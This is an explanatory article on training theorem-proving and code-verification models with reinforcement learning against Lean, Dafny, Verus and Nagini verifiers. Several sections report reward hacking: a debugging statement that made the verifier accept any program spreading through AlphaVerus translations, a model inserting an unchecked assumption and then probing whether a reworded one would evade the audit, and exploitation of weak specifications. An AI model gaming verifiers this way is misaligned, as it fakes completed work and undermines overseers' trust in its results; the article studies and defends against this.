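Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the 2024 problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but they were unable to translate one combinatorics problem during the first day.

Several problems, such as those asking for all functions with a given property, required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidate answers to each of these problems, and AlphaProof tried to disprove each candidate with ten minutes of search. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to Problem 6.

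AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of test-time training. Only five human contestants had solved Problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave the proofs full marks. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point below gold. The contestants had far less time and had to understand the problems in ordinary language, whereas experts had translated them into Lean for AlphaProof.

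### Provers that reason first and write a whole proof

A whole-proof model receives a Lean statement, writes its reasoning, and then writes a complete proof. Training is simpler because Lean checks only the finished proof, and a GRPO-style method can raise or lower the probability of the entire attempt. However, an attempt is much longer than a single tactic, so the model gets only one verdict for thousands of tokens.

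In *Kimina-Prover Preview*, Wang, Unsal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on Lean's verdict to train a general language model with 72 billion parameters. Instead of relying on an external search, the model alternates informal reasoning with pieces of Lean code before it answers. It solved 80.7 per cent of miniF2F with 8,192 attempts per problem. According to *GDEPO* (2026), which proposes a different variant of GRPO, the Kimina team began with supervised fine-tuning on a small set of examples. To keep training stable during reinforcement learning, they penalised large departures from a reference model, filtered out attempts in the wrong format, and dropped some of the updates that would have made failed attempts less likely. The benchmark score covers the finished model, so it does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the large base model or the fine-tuning.

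Hugging Face's *kimina prover rl*, a published training recipe for much smaller models in the same family, removes problems with a past success rate above 0.5 and repeats hard problems to give them more weight. Gemini writes variants of the existing problems to increase their diversity.

In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to write and repair proofs. In half of the reinforcement learning tasks, the model writes a proof from scratch, and in the other half it corrects a rejected proof using Lean's error messages. They trained only on problems that the model solved at least once but in no more than 75 per cent of attempts. They left out the penalty for departing from a reference model to encourage exploration, whereas the Kimina team had kept it for stability.

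They also adopted a looser limit on probability increases from DAPO, a relative of GRPO. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives typical values for DAPO, which let a token's probability rise by 28 per cent but fall by only 20 per cent before the limit applies. A token in an accepted proof that started with probability 0.10 can then rise to 0.128, instead of the 0.12 that a 20 per cent limit would allow. Over many updates, this lets the probability of rare but successful choices increase more.

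The 32-billion-parameter Goedel model solved 88.1 per cent of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, and 90.4 per cent when it could revise each attempt twice. With a longer context window and up to five revisions per attempt, it reached 92.7 per cent. Without revision, it needed 4,096 attempts to reach 92.2 per cent, and doubling that number brought no improvement. Five revisions of each of 32 attempts produce at most 192 proofs per problem, less than a twentieth of 4,096, although the model also has to process the earlier text for each revision. Results were clearly worse when Lin and colleagues withheld Lean's error messages and told the model only to try again, so the benefit of revision depends on those messages.

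Leanabell-Prover-V2, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, uses Lean's feedback within a single attempt. The model writes its reasoning and a proof between special markers. If Lean rejects the proof, the system inserts the error messages into the text and the model continues from there. The reward for the whole sequence depends on Lean's final verdict. Training ignores the tokens in Lean's messages, because otherwise the model would also learn to produce error messages.

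Ji and colleagues started with two existing 7-billion-parameter provers and gave each brief supervised training in using the checker. To create the training data, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, correct rejected proofs, and kept only the corrections that Lean accepted. They then had each prover attempt every candidate statement eight times and kept the statements it proved one to four times, which left 3,800 statements for one prover and 1,700 for the other. During reinforcement learning, each prover made 24 attempts at each of its statements.

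That filter is meant to favour problems on which a group of attempts will probably include both successes and failures. If the model succeeds with probability 1/8, about 96 per cent of 24-attempt groups contain both. If it succeeds with probability 1/100, about 79 per cent of groups contain only failures and give GRPO no learning signal. Ji and colleagues note that training runs rarely use more than 8 to 32 attempts per problem, whereas researchers often evaluate provers with hundreds. A small model may therefore prove a theorem in an evaluation but almost never in training.

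Leanabell-Prover-V2 uses Lean's verdict as its main reward and adds a smaller one for correct formatting. Ji and colleagues also tried a more detailed reward based on Lean's feedback, but it did not give good results.

ByteDance trained Seed-Prover 1.5, which it released in December 2025, with reinforcement learning on long sessions in which the system could call Lean and other tools repeatedly. ByteDance reported that the system solved 88 per cent of PutnamBench. Seed-Prover 1.5's predecessor had solved 331 of the 644 problems, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2, but Lin and colleagues point out that the predecessor's computing budget was unclear and probably much larger than Goedel-Prover-V2's.

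| System | What it samples | What counts as success | Which problems it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Single tactics within a search | An accepted proof or disproof, preferably short | New problems and those with mixed results |
| Kimina-Prover | Reasoning and a whole proof | An accepted proof | Success rate up to 0.5, in the recipe for small models |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | A whole proof, or a correction of one | An accepted proof, with a penalty for excessive length | Success rate above 0 and up to 0.75 |
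| Leanabell-Prover-V2 | Reasoning, a proof and revisions after errors | An accepted proof, plus a small reward for format | Success rate from 1/8 to 1/2 |

### How much reinforcement learning adds

It is hard to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed to these results. Lin and colleagues compared versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 after 60, 80 and 90 training steps. The success rate on the first attempt kept rising. With 32 attempts, the rate levelled off for proofs written from scratch but kept rising when the model could correct its errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that correction gained more because the supervised stage had provided too few good examples of it.

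Leanabell-Prover-V2 improved on one of its starting models by 5.3 percentage points with 32 attempts and by 3.2 with 128. It improved on the other, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, by 1 point with 32 attempts and by 2 with 128. These gains combine the effects of supervised training, reinforcement learning and access to Lean during the attempt. An attempt may include several calls to the checker, so 128 attempts can take more computation than 128 attempts by the original model.

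The starting points complicate the comparison further. Goedel-Prover-V2 first learned from proofs written by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which had itself undergone reinforcement learning on theorems broken into subgoals. One of Leanabell's starting models was a small version of Kimina-Prover, trained to imitate the large one. These apparently supervised baselines therefore already benefit from another team's reinforcement learning, so a gain of a few points over them probably understates what the method can do. AlphaProof offers a cleaner comparison, since the Lean proofs its network was trained on before the main loop were all written by humans. The loop improved its results substantially but required a large amount of computation.

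### The cost of checking

Every reward requires Lean to run. AlphaProof tries six tactics in each simulation, so a search with the maximum of 16,000 simulations can execute up to 96,000 tactics. A model that writes whole proofs needs fewer but longer checks. If each update in Leanabell-Prover-V2 covers 128 statements with 24 attempts each, Lean must check at least 3,072 proofs per update. At ten seconds per proof, a single Lean process would need about eight and a half hours. Running 256 processes in parallel would cut this to two minutes, reducing the time that expensive graphics processors sit idle. Servers that run these processes also save time by keeping mathlib loaded between checks.

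Hubert and colleagues modified Lean for this workload. They ran many proof states in parallel and compiled frequently used tactics into C, which made some of them six times faster. Some tactics can run almost indefinitely or generate enormous numbers, so the team limited the size of integers and checked resource use more often. They also limited each tactic's elapsed time and applied Lean's own limit on computational steps, which are counted in units called heartbeats.

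To save time, AlphaProof also leaves the full check until a proof is complete. While it works on one subgoal, a temporary placeholder stands in for the others, which lets it treat each subgoal as a separate problem. The finished proof must not contain placeholders, so AlphaProof rechecks every complete proof with the standard Lean program and confirms that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

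Time limits can cause correct proofs to be rejected. If the limit is on elapsed time, the outcome may depend on how busy the machine is, as with Dafny. The problem statement in Leanabell's example prompt switches off Lean's heartbeat limit, so a limit on elapsed time is the natural way to stop a proof check that runs too long.

The damage from a false rejection depends on the learning rule. AlphaProof discards unsuccessful attempts, so it loses a useful example but doesn't learn to avoid the proof. GRPO penalizes the tactics in the rejected proof. If two of eight attempts are correct, each should have an advantage of 1.73. If one of them times out, its advantage falls to −0.38 and the other's rises to 2.65, so training makes the timed-out proof less likely even though it is correct. If long computations cause most of the timeouts, the model will gradually shift toward proofs that Lean can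 check quickly. This may save computation, but it could also steer the model away from the only workable approach to a hard theorem.

### What is known about general-purpose models

Teams that build specialised provers have described in detail how they use Lean. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) cites two recent provers, LongCat-Flash-Prover, which combines reinforcement learning with tool use, and OProver, which also works as an agent.

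The role of Lean rewards in training the general-purpose frontier models of 2026 is much less certain. A high score on a Lean benchmark doesn't show that a model was trained with them, because the model might have learned from Lean code on the web or from a specialised prover's proofs, or it might use Lean only while answering. To settle the question, a developer would have to say whether it used Lean's verdict as a reward, as a filter for training data or only as a tool.

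Google DeepMind has disclosed that it used Lean's verdict to help train a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, though this was a specialised translator for AlphaProof and not the model released to the public. To improve the translator, Hubert and colleagues had it formalise problems for which they already had an expert's Lean version. AlphaProof then tried to prove that the two statements were equivalent, and each successful translation became a training example.

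## How are coding models trained against program verifiers?

A theorem prover in Lean works on a fixed statement, but a coding model may have to write just the proof annotations, both the annotations and the code, or the specification too. Writing more of these gives the model more ways to get its output accepted by the verifier.

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes | What acceptance establishes |
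|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation writing | Specification and code | Annotations | The given code meets the given specification |
| Verified code generation | Specification | Code and annotations | The model's code meets the given specification |
| Specification writing | A description, or a program in another language | All three parts | The model's code meets the model's own specification |

A model that writes its own code can choose a version that is easier to prove. DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, includes a teaching exercise on a method that must return n². The exercise's comments describe a loop that adds up odd numbers, which takes several invariants to prove. The model can instead return n × n, which Dafny accepts without annotations. This is legitimate because the specification constrains only the result. But a model that also writes the specification could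 require only that a search return a non-negative number. Almost any program would meet that requirement, and the verifier's result would not show that the specification was too weak.

### Self-training on verified programs

In 2024, Verus was so new that fewer than ten public repositories used it, whereas programmers had been writing Dafny for over a decade. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, therefore had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, translate 562 Dafny programs into Verus, specifications included. Each round of their loop has four steps:

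1. The model writes 256 translations of a Dafny program, and Verus checks them.
2. If Verus accepts none, the model repairs the most promising ones in a tree search. A translation ranks higher if Verus verifies more of its functions and reports fewer errors.
3. Filters discard accepted translations that look wrong. A rule searches for constructs that switch off checking, and a prompted model compares the translation with the original. Another prompted model tries to satisfy the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.
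4. The surviving translations and repairs become examples in the prompts for the next round.

The loop produced 247 translations without changing the model's weights. These translations then served as examples for verified code generation on 85 functions from HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark. With 256 attempts per function, Llama solved 10 functions using a few hand-written examples, 23 using the translations, and 28 when it could also repair its attempts by tree search. The translations also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 27.1 to 37.7 per cent.

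Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 programs without the filters. One early translation contained a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept any program. That translation entered the pool of examples, and soon every translation used the statement. When the researchers blocked it, translations used incomplete specifications and other debugging features instead. So a loop can spread shortcuts even if it only copies accepted examples into prompts.

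In *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024) updated the weights of an open model, DeepSeekCoder. GPT-4o first rewrote small programs in the part of Rust that Verus supports and drafted the initial specifications and proofs. After a month of continuous use, it had proved fewer than 20 per cent of the programs, but this was enough to start expert iteration with DeepSeekCoder, which trained on proofs that Verus accepted and on pairs of a failed proof and its later correction.

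Chen and colleagues used test cases to filter their model-written specifications. A specification survived if it allowed at least 80 per cent of the recorded outputs and ruled out at least 60 per cent of randomly altered ones. They kept incomplete specifications because complete ones would have been too hard to prove early on. They discarded those that Verus can prove without annotations, since these teach the model nothing about writing annotations. The process yielded 9,706 verified functions. On a benchmark that supplied the code and human-written specifications, the trained model proved 43 per cent of the functions directly, compared with 12 per cent for GPT-4o. It reached 79 per cent when it could also revise failed proofs, although revision gives it extra attempts.

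Both projects relied mainly on complete successes. Failed attempts are hard to score because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the solver checks a whole function at once, and an annotation that fails may still be close to a useful one. The simplest score is the number of errors. *Proof2Silicon* (Jha, Wan and Chen, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that edits the prompts of a frozen code model, with a penalty that grows by 0.2 for each error Dafny reports. But leaving out a difficult invariant can remove an error without bringing the proof any closer.

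### Training inside a live verifier

Ma and colleagues, in a paper from October 2026, and *Re:Form*, which trains models on Dafny, are among the few to apply reinforcement learning directly to program verifiers. Ma and colleagues cover annotation writing, which they call annotation repair, and verified code generation, and they give the model the specification in both tasks. They score every attempt against a list of obligations that the model cannot alter.

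Removing the annotations from DafnyBench programs produced 782 repair tasks, and removing both the annotations and the code produced 750 code generation tasks. A second benchmark, SWE-Proof, pairs 500 reported issues in widely used Python projects with Nagini programs that model the behaviour each fix requires. Its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench.

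The model works on a task for up to 20 turns. In each turn, it can verify its program, run it on an input, check it for rule violations or submit it. On code generation tasks, it can also request help from a second model. The environment keeps its own record of the verifier's results, so the model gains nothing by claiming success. The model can submit repeatedly, and its best submission determines the reward.

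In one logged episode, the program counts how often a key occurs in an array and reports whether the count is exactly one. The model's first submission included the false invariant that the count never exceeds one, and scored 0.33. The second linked the count to the reported answer and scored 0.67. The third added an assertion that Dafny could not prove and scored 1. The fourth added the missing fact, that the first `i` elements are the whole array once `i` equals its length. Dafny accepted this version, which scored 3, and this became the episode's reward because only the best submission counts. In another episode on the same program, the model never found the missing fact and ran out of turns after 18 submissions. Its best score was 1, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would have given the episode 0.

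### The obligation ratio

The partial scores come from the obligation ratio Ω. Obligations fall into five categories: postconditions, preconditions of called methods, safety (such as array bounds), invariants and termination. Before an episode starts, the environment verifies the stripped program and counts the obligations N_c that remain open in each category c. If the verifier reports e_c failures in that category for a submission, then

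r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c

Ω = sum of w_c × r_c / sum of w_c

where both sums cover only categories with at least one open obligation. A program that does not compile gets Ω = 0. The weights w_c depend on the task:

| Task | Postconditions | Preconditions | Safety | Invariants | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Annotation repair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

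Because the counts are fixed in advance, adding a trivially true invariant does not increase the model's reward. The weights are unequal for a related reason. Ma and colleagues note that with equal weights, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of its postcondition would score about as well as one that proves the postcondition for a simple case.

The ratio can still overstate progress, as in the third submission of the counting example. When Dafny cannot prove an assertion, it reports an error but assumes the assertion is true when checking the rest of the method. The postcondition followed from the unproved assertion, so the postcondition no longer counted as a failure, and the assertion itself was not on the fixed list. Ω therefore rose to 1 even though the proof still had a gap, now at the assertion. A complete proof scores much higher, which limits the effect of this overstatement.

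### Hidden probes

A specification doesn't list the intermediate facts that a proof needs. In annotation repair, the environment gets these facts from a reference proof that the model never sees. It inserts each reference annotation into the submission as an assertion, called a hidden probe, and checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. The environment adds these probes to the fixed list of obligations.

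Inserting the probes as loop invariants would give the model false credit. In the `Search` method from the opening section, suppose the model writes only the invariant that `pos` lies within bounds, and the probe is that `key` does not occur before `pos`. As an invariant, the probe would hold on entry, and the verifier could assume it at the start of each iteration while proving that the iteration preserves it, so the proof would succeed without any help from the model. As an assertion at the start of the loop, the probe fails because it doesn't follow from the bounds on `pos`. Ma and colleagues tested this on programs with only trivial invariants. Most probes passed as invariants, but only about a third of that number passed as assertions.

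About two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench follow from the stripped program alone, so the environment drops them. This leaves most repair tasks with no probes, and the probes add detail mainly on harder tasks. A model that finds a different valid proof may fail some probes but still gets the full bonus for verification. Code generation uses no probes because the model may write different code from the code the reference proof was written for.

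### The audit and the final score

A model can also get a program accepted by changing the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it should prove. An audit checks for both. It compares each clause of the specification with the original, allowing changes in formatting or in the order of independent clauses but rejecting a weaker postcondition or a stronger precondition. In annotation repair, it also rejects changes to the executable code. Finally, it searches the proof for unchecked assumptions, unproved axioms and instructions that exclude code from verification, unless the benchmark's author put them there.

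The score of a submission is

s = Ω − 1 × [specification changed] − 3 × [proof check failed] + 2 × [verified and both checks passed]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The published formula ties the bonus only to verification and the proof check, but the text and the logged scores show that a changed specification forfeits it too.

Consider an invented code generation task with four postconditions, two safety obligations and one termination obligation. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 1.75. Three submissions would score as follows:

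| Submission | Ω | Penalty or bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proves two postconditions, one safety obligation and termination | (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1) / 1.75 = 0.57 | None | 0.57 |
| Weakens a postcondition, after which the verifier reports no errors | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Proves everything with the specification intact | 1 | +2 | 3 |

If the first submission instead used an unchecked assumption to cover its gaps, the verifier would accept it, but it would score 1 − 3 = −2. An episode without any submission scores −1.5, because without this penalty the model learned early in training to stop submitting. Each turn without a valid action and each resubmission of an unchanged program subtracts another 0.25. Ma and colleagues describe −1.5 as better than any dishonest attempt, but a changed specification scores higher, between −1 and 0, and only a failed proof check scores lower.

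GRPO then compares whole episodes on the same task. If three of four episodes score 0.57 and the fourth scores 0.71 because it proves one more postcondition, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. A pass-or-fail reward would produce the same advantages if one of the four episodes succeeded, so even a small difference between failed attempts has a large effect on training.

The audit changed the model's behaviour. At the start of training, between 10 and 45 per cent of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to nearly zero. In one early episode, the given contract was impossible to satisfy, and the model used an unchecked assumption to complete the proof. The verifier accepted the program, but the audit lowered its score to −3. The model's next turn included reasoning about whether a differently worded assumption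 would pass. The proof check depends on a list of forbidden constructs, so the falling failure rate is evidence only about the shortcuts on that list.

### A frozen proof specialist

Most base models write code better than they write proofs. Ma and colleagues therefore train one model to repair annotations, then freeze its weights and use it to assist a second model that is learning to generate code. Whenever the second model submits a program, the frozen model replaces the program's annotations. The environment scores both versions and keeps the higher score, so a bad replacement can't lower the result.

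With the specialist, the largest model verified 93.5 per cent of held-out DafnyBench programs, compared with 88.7 per cent without it. The higher figure is therefore the result of two models working together. Across held-out evaluations during training, the specialist completed the proof in 165 of 1,589 episodes in which the model's own version had failed. The main model wrote about as many annotations with the specialist as without it, so it had not simply shifted the proof work to the specialist. The smallest model did not improve with a specialist, since its specialist was also weak.

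### What the richer reward achieved

The main comparison used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model with 35 billion parameters. The percentages of held-out DafnyBench tasks verified were:

| Training signal | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Imitation of reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Obligation ratio, penalties and bonus | 76.7 | 93.5 |

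Results with the partial-credit and pass-or-fail rewards differ by two programs out of 129 on annotation repair and by 28 out of 124 on code generation. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gap to tasks on which every episode fails, where a pass-or-fail reward provides no signal. That is plausible, but the pass-or-fail version also lacked the special penalties for changed specifications and unchecked assumptions, so the gain from partial credit alone is unknown. Imitation may have done badly partly because its examples were finished programs, while the test required work over many turns.

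Training also made the model more likely to recover from a failed first submission. Among held-out episodes that began with a failure, 38 per cent ended in success early in the code generation run on DafnyBench, and 54 per cent did late in the run. The trained model nearly equalled Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on code generation but remained well behind it on annotation repair, where Sonnet verified 90.7 per cent under the same protocol.

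On SWE-Proof, the reported rates rose from 3.1 to 68.8 per cent for repair and from 56.3 to 100 per cent for code generation. The repair result suggests that partial credit can get training started even when almost none of the model's outputs verify, but only if the model is capable enough. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer never exceeded 3.4 per cent on repair.

The size of the SWE-Proof test is unclear. Ma and colleagues say that all their figures cover the complete held-out sets of 58 repair tasks and 109 code generation tasks. But no whole number of successes out of 58 gives 3.1 or 68.8 per cent, and none out of 109 gives 56.3 per cent. All four reported rates match fractions of 32 (1/32, 22/32, 18/32 and 32/32). If each evaluation covered only 32 tasks, a model could get a perfect score and still have a true failure rate of several per cent.

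### Repairing the actual repository

A verified Nagini program models the behaviour that a fix requires but doesn't change the Python project. In a further experiment, the model had to submit both a verified program and a patch for the project. The reward for the patch came from the project's own tests, which the model could not see. The reward increased for failing tests that the patch fixed, decreased for tests that it broke, and included a bonus of 3 for a complete fix.

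With the specialist, the share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6 to 72.5 per cent, or from 65 to 79 issues out of 109. Without it, the share rose from 62.4 to 68.8 per cent, with no statistically clear trend over the run. Since the tests supplied part of the reward, the gain doesn't establish that learning to prove programs improves patches, which would take a comparison with a model trained on the tests alone. This run began from a checkpoint trained on SWE-Proof code generation, a simpler task on which it had a perfect score, but the model verified only 76.1 per cent of the Nagini programs when it also had to write a patch.

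### Transfer to Verus

Ma's team then tested the DafnyBench model on HumanEval tasks in Verus, a verifier it had not been trained on. The model solved 34 of 93 code generation tasks (36.6 per cent), up from 16 (17.2 per cent) before training. On annotation repair it went from 8 to 11 of 84 tasks, which could easily be chance. In code generation, 70 per cent of the trained model's turns contained no valid action, up from 51 per cent before training, and it usually ran out of turns. Ma and colleagues think it struggled with the syntax of Rust and Verus. Its improved strategy therefore seems to have transferred to Verus better than its command of the language.

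The same model improved from 67.9 to 92.4 per cent on HumanEval code generation in Dafny. The model trained on SWE-Proof improved from 40.7 to 54.4 per cent in Nagini, but the gain is too small to be conclusive on 90 tasks.

### Choosing the best checkpoint

For each run on the training benchmarks, Ma and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. They evaluated every five steps, and the main runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each result is the best of roughly 22 to 37 evaluations. This favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those tasks. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate validation set would have avoided this bias.

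With 124 tasks, a success rate near 71 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Checkpoint selection could explain the small difference in annotation repair, but it is unlikely to explain the 22.5-point gap in code generation, especially since the pass-or-fail run benefited from the same selection. Repeated training runs would still be useful, because two runs with the same settings can end at different levels. Checkpoint selection affects the transfer results less, because the team chose those checkpoints on other benchmarks.

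### A smaller experiment with Dafny

Tan worked with a much smaller budget and an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training set had 618 programming problems, each with a description, a Dafny specification and an empty method to fill in. The model made eight single-turn attempts at each problem. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the contract or used known ways to disable verification also earned 0.

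The small reward for compiling matters when success is rare. If the model succeeds in 2.2 per cent of attempts on every problem, about 84 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success. The compilation reward still distinguishes between attempts in many of those groups. It teaches the model to write valid Dafny, but it does not measure how much of the proof is complete, which the obligation ratio does.

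The verified reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent in this first experiment, but much of the gain was misleading because the model had learned to exploit specifications that required too little. Tan removed the vulnerable problems and trained again, this time with verifier feedback over several turns, and the pass rate rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. This result is better evidence of skill than the earlier 58.1 per cent. It can't be compared with the 93.5 per cent on DafnyBench, because the models, problems and assistance differed, but both projects found that verifier feedback can improve a model well beyond its starting point.

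### Timeouts and unstable proofs

Ma and colleagues allow 30 seconds for a Dafny check and 90 for Nagini, and treat a timeout as a failure. A correct program that times out therefore loses the bonus of 2. In Tan's single-turn experiment, it would earn 0.1, the same as a program that only compiles.

Partial credit adds another kind of noise. Suppose the solver fails to prove the same postcondition in three of four equally good, unfinished attempts and proves it in the fourth. The scores could then be 0.57 three times and 0.71 once, as in the earlier example, and GRPO would strongly reinforce the lucky attempt. Under a pass-or-fail reward, all four would score 0 and the difference would have no effect. The obligation ratio makes failed attempts informative, but it also makes training more sensitive to chance variation in the solver's results.

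Letting the model submit over several turns reduces the risk that a correct program goes unrewarded, because the model can make a small edit and try again, and needs only one success. The environment reuses its earlier verdict if the program is unchanged and reruns the solver if it was edited. However, with more attempts, the model may also be rewarded for fragile proofs that fail after the next edit or software update.

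A longer time limit would probably not slow training much, because verification ran alongside text generation in this system and shortening the limit did not speed up training. Differences between verifier installations are harder to remove. When Ma and colleagues rechecked the published solutions to HumanEval, 14 of 106 failed in Nagini and one of 132 failed in Dafny. They excluded these tasks and recorded the exact Dafny and Nagini versions, because a different version could give the same program a different reward.

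## Why is a pass-or-fail verdict hard to learn from, and what helps?

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so a group is useful only if the checker accepts some attempts and rejects others. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds and G the number of attempts in the group. If the attempts are independent, all of them succeed with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining groups contain both verdicts:

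share of informative groups = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With eight attempts and p = 0.5, the share is 1 − 0.004 − 0.004, or about 99 per cent. With p = 0.001, it is 0.8 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | Informative groups, G = 8 (%) | Informative groups, G = 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 57.0 | 96.6 |
| 0.5 | 99.2 | nearly 100 |
| 0.1 | 57.0 | 96.6 |
| 0.01 | 7.7 | 27.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

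A theorem that the model nearly always proves gives as little signal as one it almost never proves. The lack of signal matters less for the easy theorem, because the model has little left to learn from it, but the theorem still uses up attempts and checking time.

Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts that hard problems require. When p is small, the share of groups that are informative is roughly G × p, so a group four times as large is informative about four times as often but takes four times as many attempts. At p = 0.001, the model needs about 1,000 attempts for each informative group with either group size.

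*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often models earn no reward on ordinary mathematics problems scored by final-answer matching. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned none on 45.6 per cent of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on 82.9 per cent of a harder collection. After one pass of GRPO through the training problems, the figures were still 39.9 and 78.2 per cent. A model with 7 billion parameters did only slightly better.

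Training on a group of attempts that all fail can even make the model worse. Some systems, such as Kimina-Prover, penalise departures from a reference model. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this penalty still acts when the reward doesn't show the model how to improve, so the model may drift back towards the reference and lose skill on hard problems.

### How little a rejection reveals

A proof that is one step short, a page of nonsense and an attempt to prove a false statement all score 0. For a false statement, the probability p that an attempt passes is exactly 0, so sampling a larger group of attempts doesn't help.

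A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit of information when an attempt is equally likely to pass or fail. When the chance of passing is 0.001, the verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average. The model has to use this small amount of information to improve very long outputs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) report that their largest model writes about 6,750 tokens per attempt on miniF2F when it reasons before proving.

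A pass-or-fail verdict also hides progress on long proofs. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. It then completes the proof with probability 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model improves to 0.8 per step, a large gain in skill, the success rate is still only about 0.012, and more than 90 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain only failures.

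### Resampling until the verdicts differ

One remedy is to train only on groups of attempts with mixed verdicts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called dynamic sampling. The system makes 16 attempts at each problem, discards every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed, and draws more problems until the batch is full. Without this filter, each batch contains fewer useful groups as the model masters more problems, and the updates become noisier.

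They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. Plain GRPO reached 30 per cent. Several other changes raised this to 42, and adding dynamic sampling last brought it to 50, the largest single gain. The experiment doesn't show how much dynamic sampling would help without the other changes.

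The extra computation depends on how many groups the filter discards. If 79 per cent of problems yield no success, as Agrawal and colleagues found for their 7-billion-parameter model on the harder collection, the system has to sample nearly five groups for each one it keeps. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, because their system already spent much of its time waiting for the longest answers and needed fewer updates to reach the same score. This may not hold for theorem proving, where Lean would also have to check every discarded proof.

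Not every team has seen a benefit. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers required substantially more computation without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove the correct answers to a problem and leave only the worse ones to compare. However, DAPO's rule keeps or discards each group as a whole, so the experiment may have tested a different filter.

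A filter also does nothing for the hardest problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, hard problems usually produce only failures, so the filter drops them and training concentrates on a narrow band of medium difficulty. It instead proposes adaptive sampling, which gives problems different numbers of attempts. This can find a rare success, but at a success rate of p = 0.001, the first success still takes about 1,000 attempts on average.

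*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard problems, which requires changing fewer than 30 lines of DAPO's code. GRPO already gives a single correct answer among eight attempts an advantage of 2.65. Raising it further makes better use of a correct answer once the model has found one, but would also strengthen the effect of any false accept.

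The Goedel and Leanabell teams selected their problems by measured success rate. This avoids having to discard problems repeatedly, but the measurements go out of date as the model improves.

### Splitting a theorem into subgoals

A theorem that the model can't prove in one attempt may consist of parts that it can. If the 20-step proof splits into four independent parts of five steps each, the model proves each part with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17. About 77 per cent of eight-attempt groups on a part are informative, compared with 0.6 per cent for the whole theorem. Proving all four parts takes about 24 attempts on average, while proving the theorem in one piece takes about 1,250.

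Ren and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built their training data this way. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, plans the proof in ordinary language and writes a Lean sketch in which each `have` line states an intermediate result and `sorry` stands in for its proof. A simple sketch might look like this:

```lean
theorem product_bound (a b : ℝ) (h : a + b = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  have h1 : b = 2 - a := by sorry
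  have h2 : a * b = 1 - (a - 1) ^ 2 := by sorry
  nlinarith [h2, sq_nonneg (a - 1)]
```

The system turns each `have` line into a separate theorem and gives it to a prover with 7 billion parameters, which takes much less compute to run than DeepSeek-V3. The theorem for `h2` includes `h1` as an assumption, so the prover only has to substitute 2 − a for b and simplify. Once the prover has proved every part, the system replaces the `sorry` lines with these proofs to complete the proof of the original theorem.

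Ren and colleagues used the subgoals in training in two ways. First, they added them to the statements for expert iteration, both with and without the earlier results as assumptions, to create a curriculum of varying difficulty. Second, they collected theorems that the small prover couldn't prove whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. This gave them several hundred complete proofs, which they combined with DeepSeek-V3's written plans and used to prepare a 671-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning.

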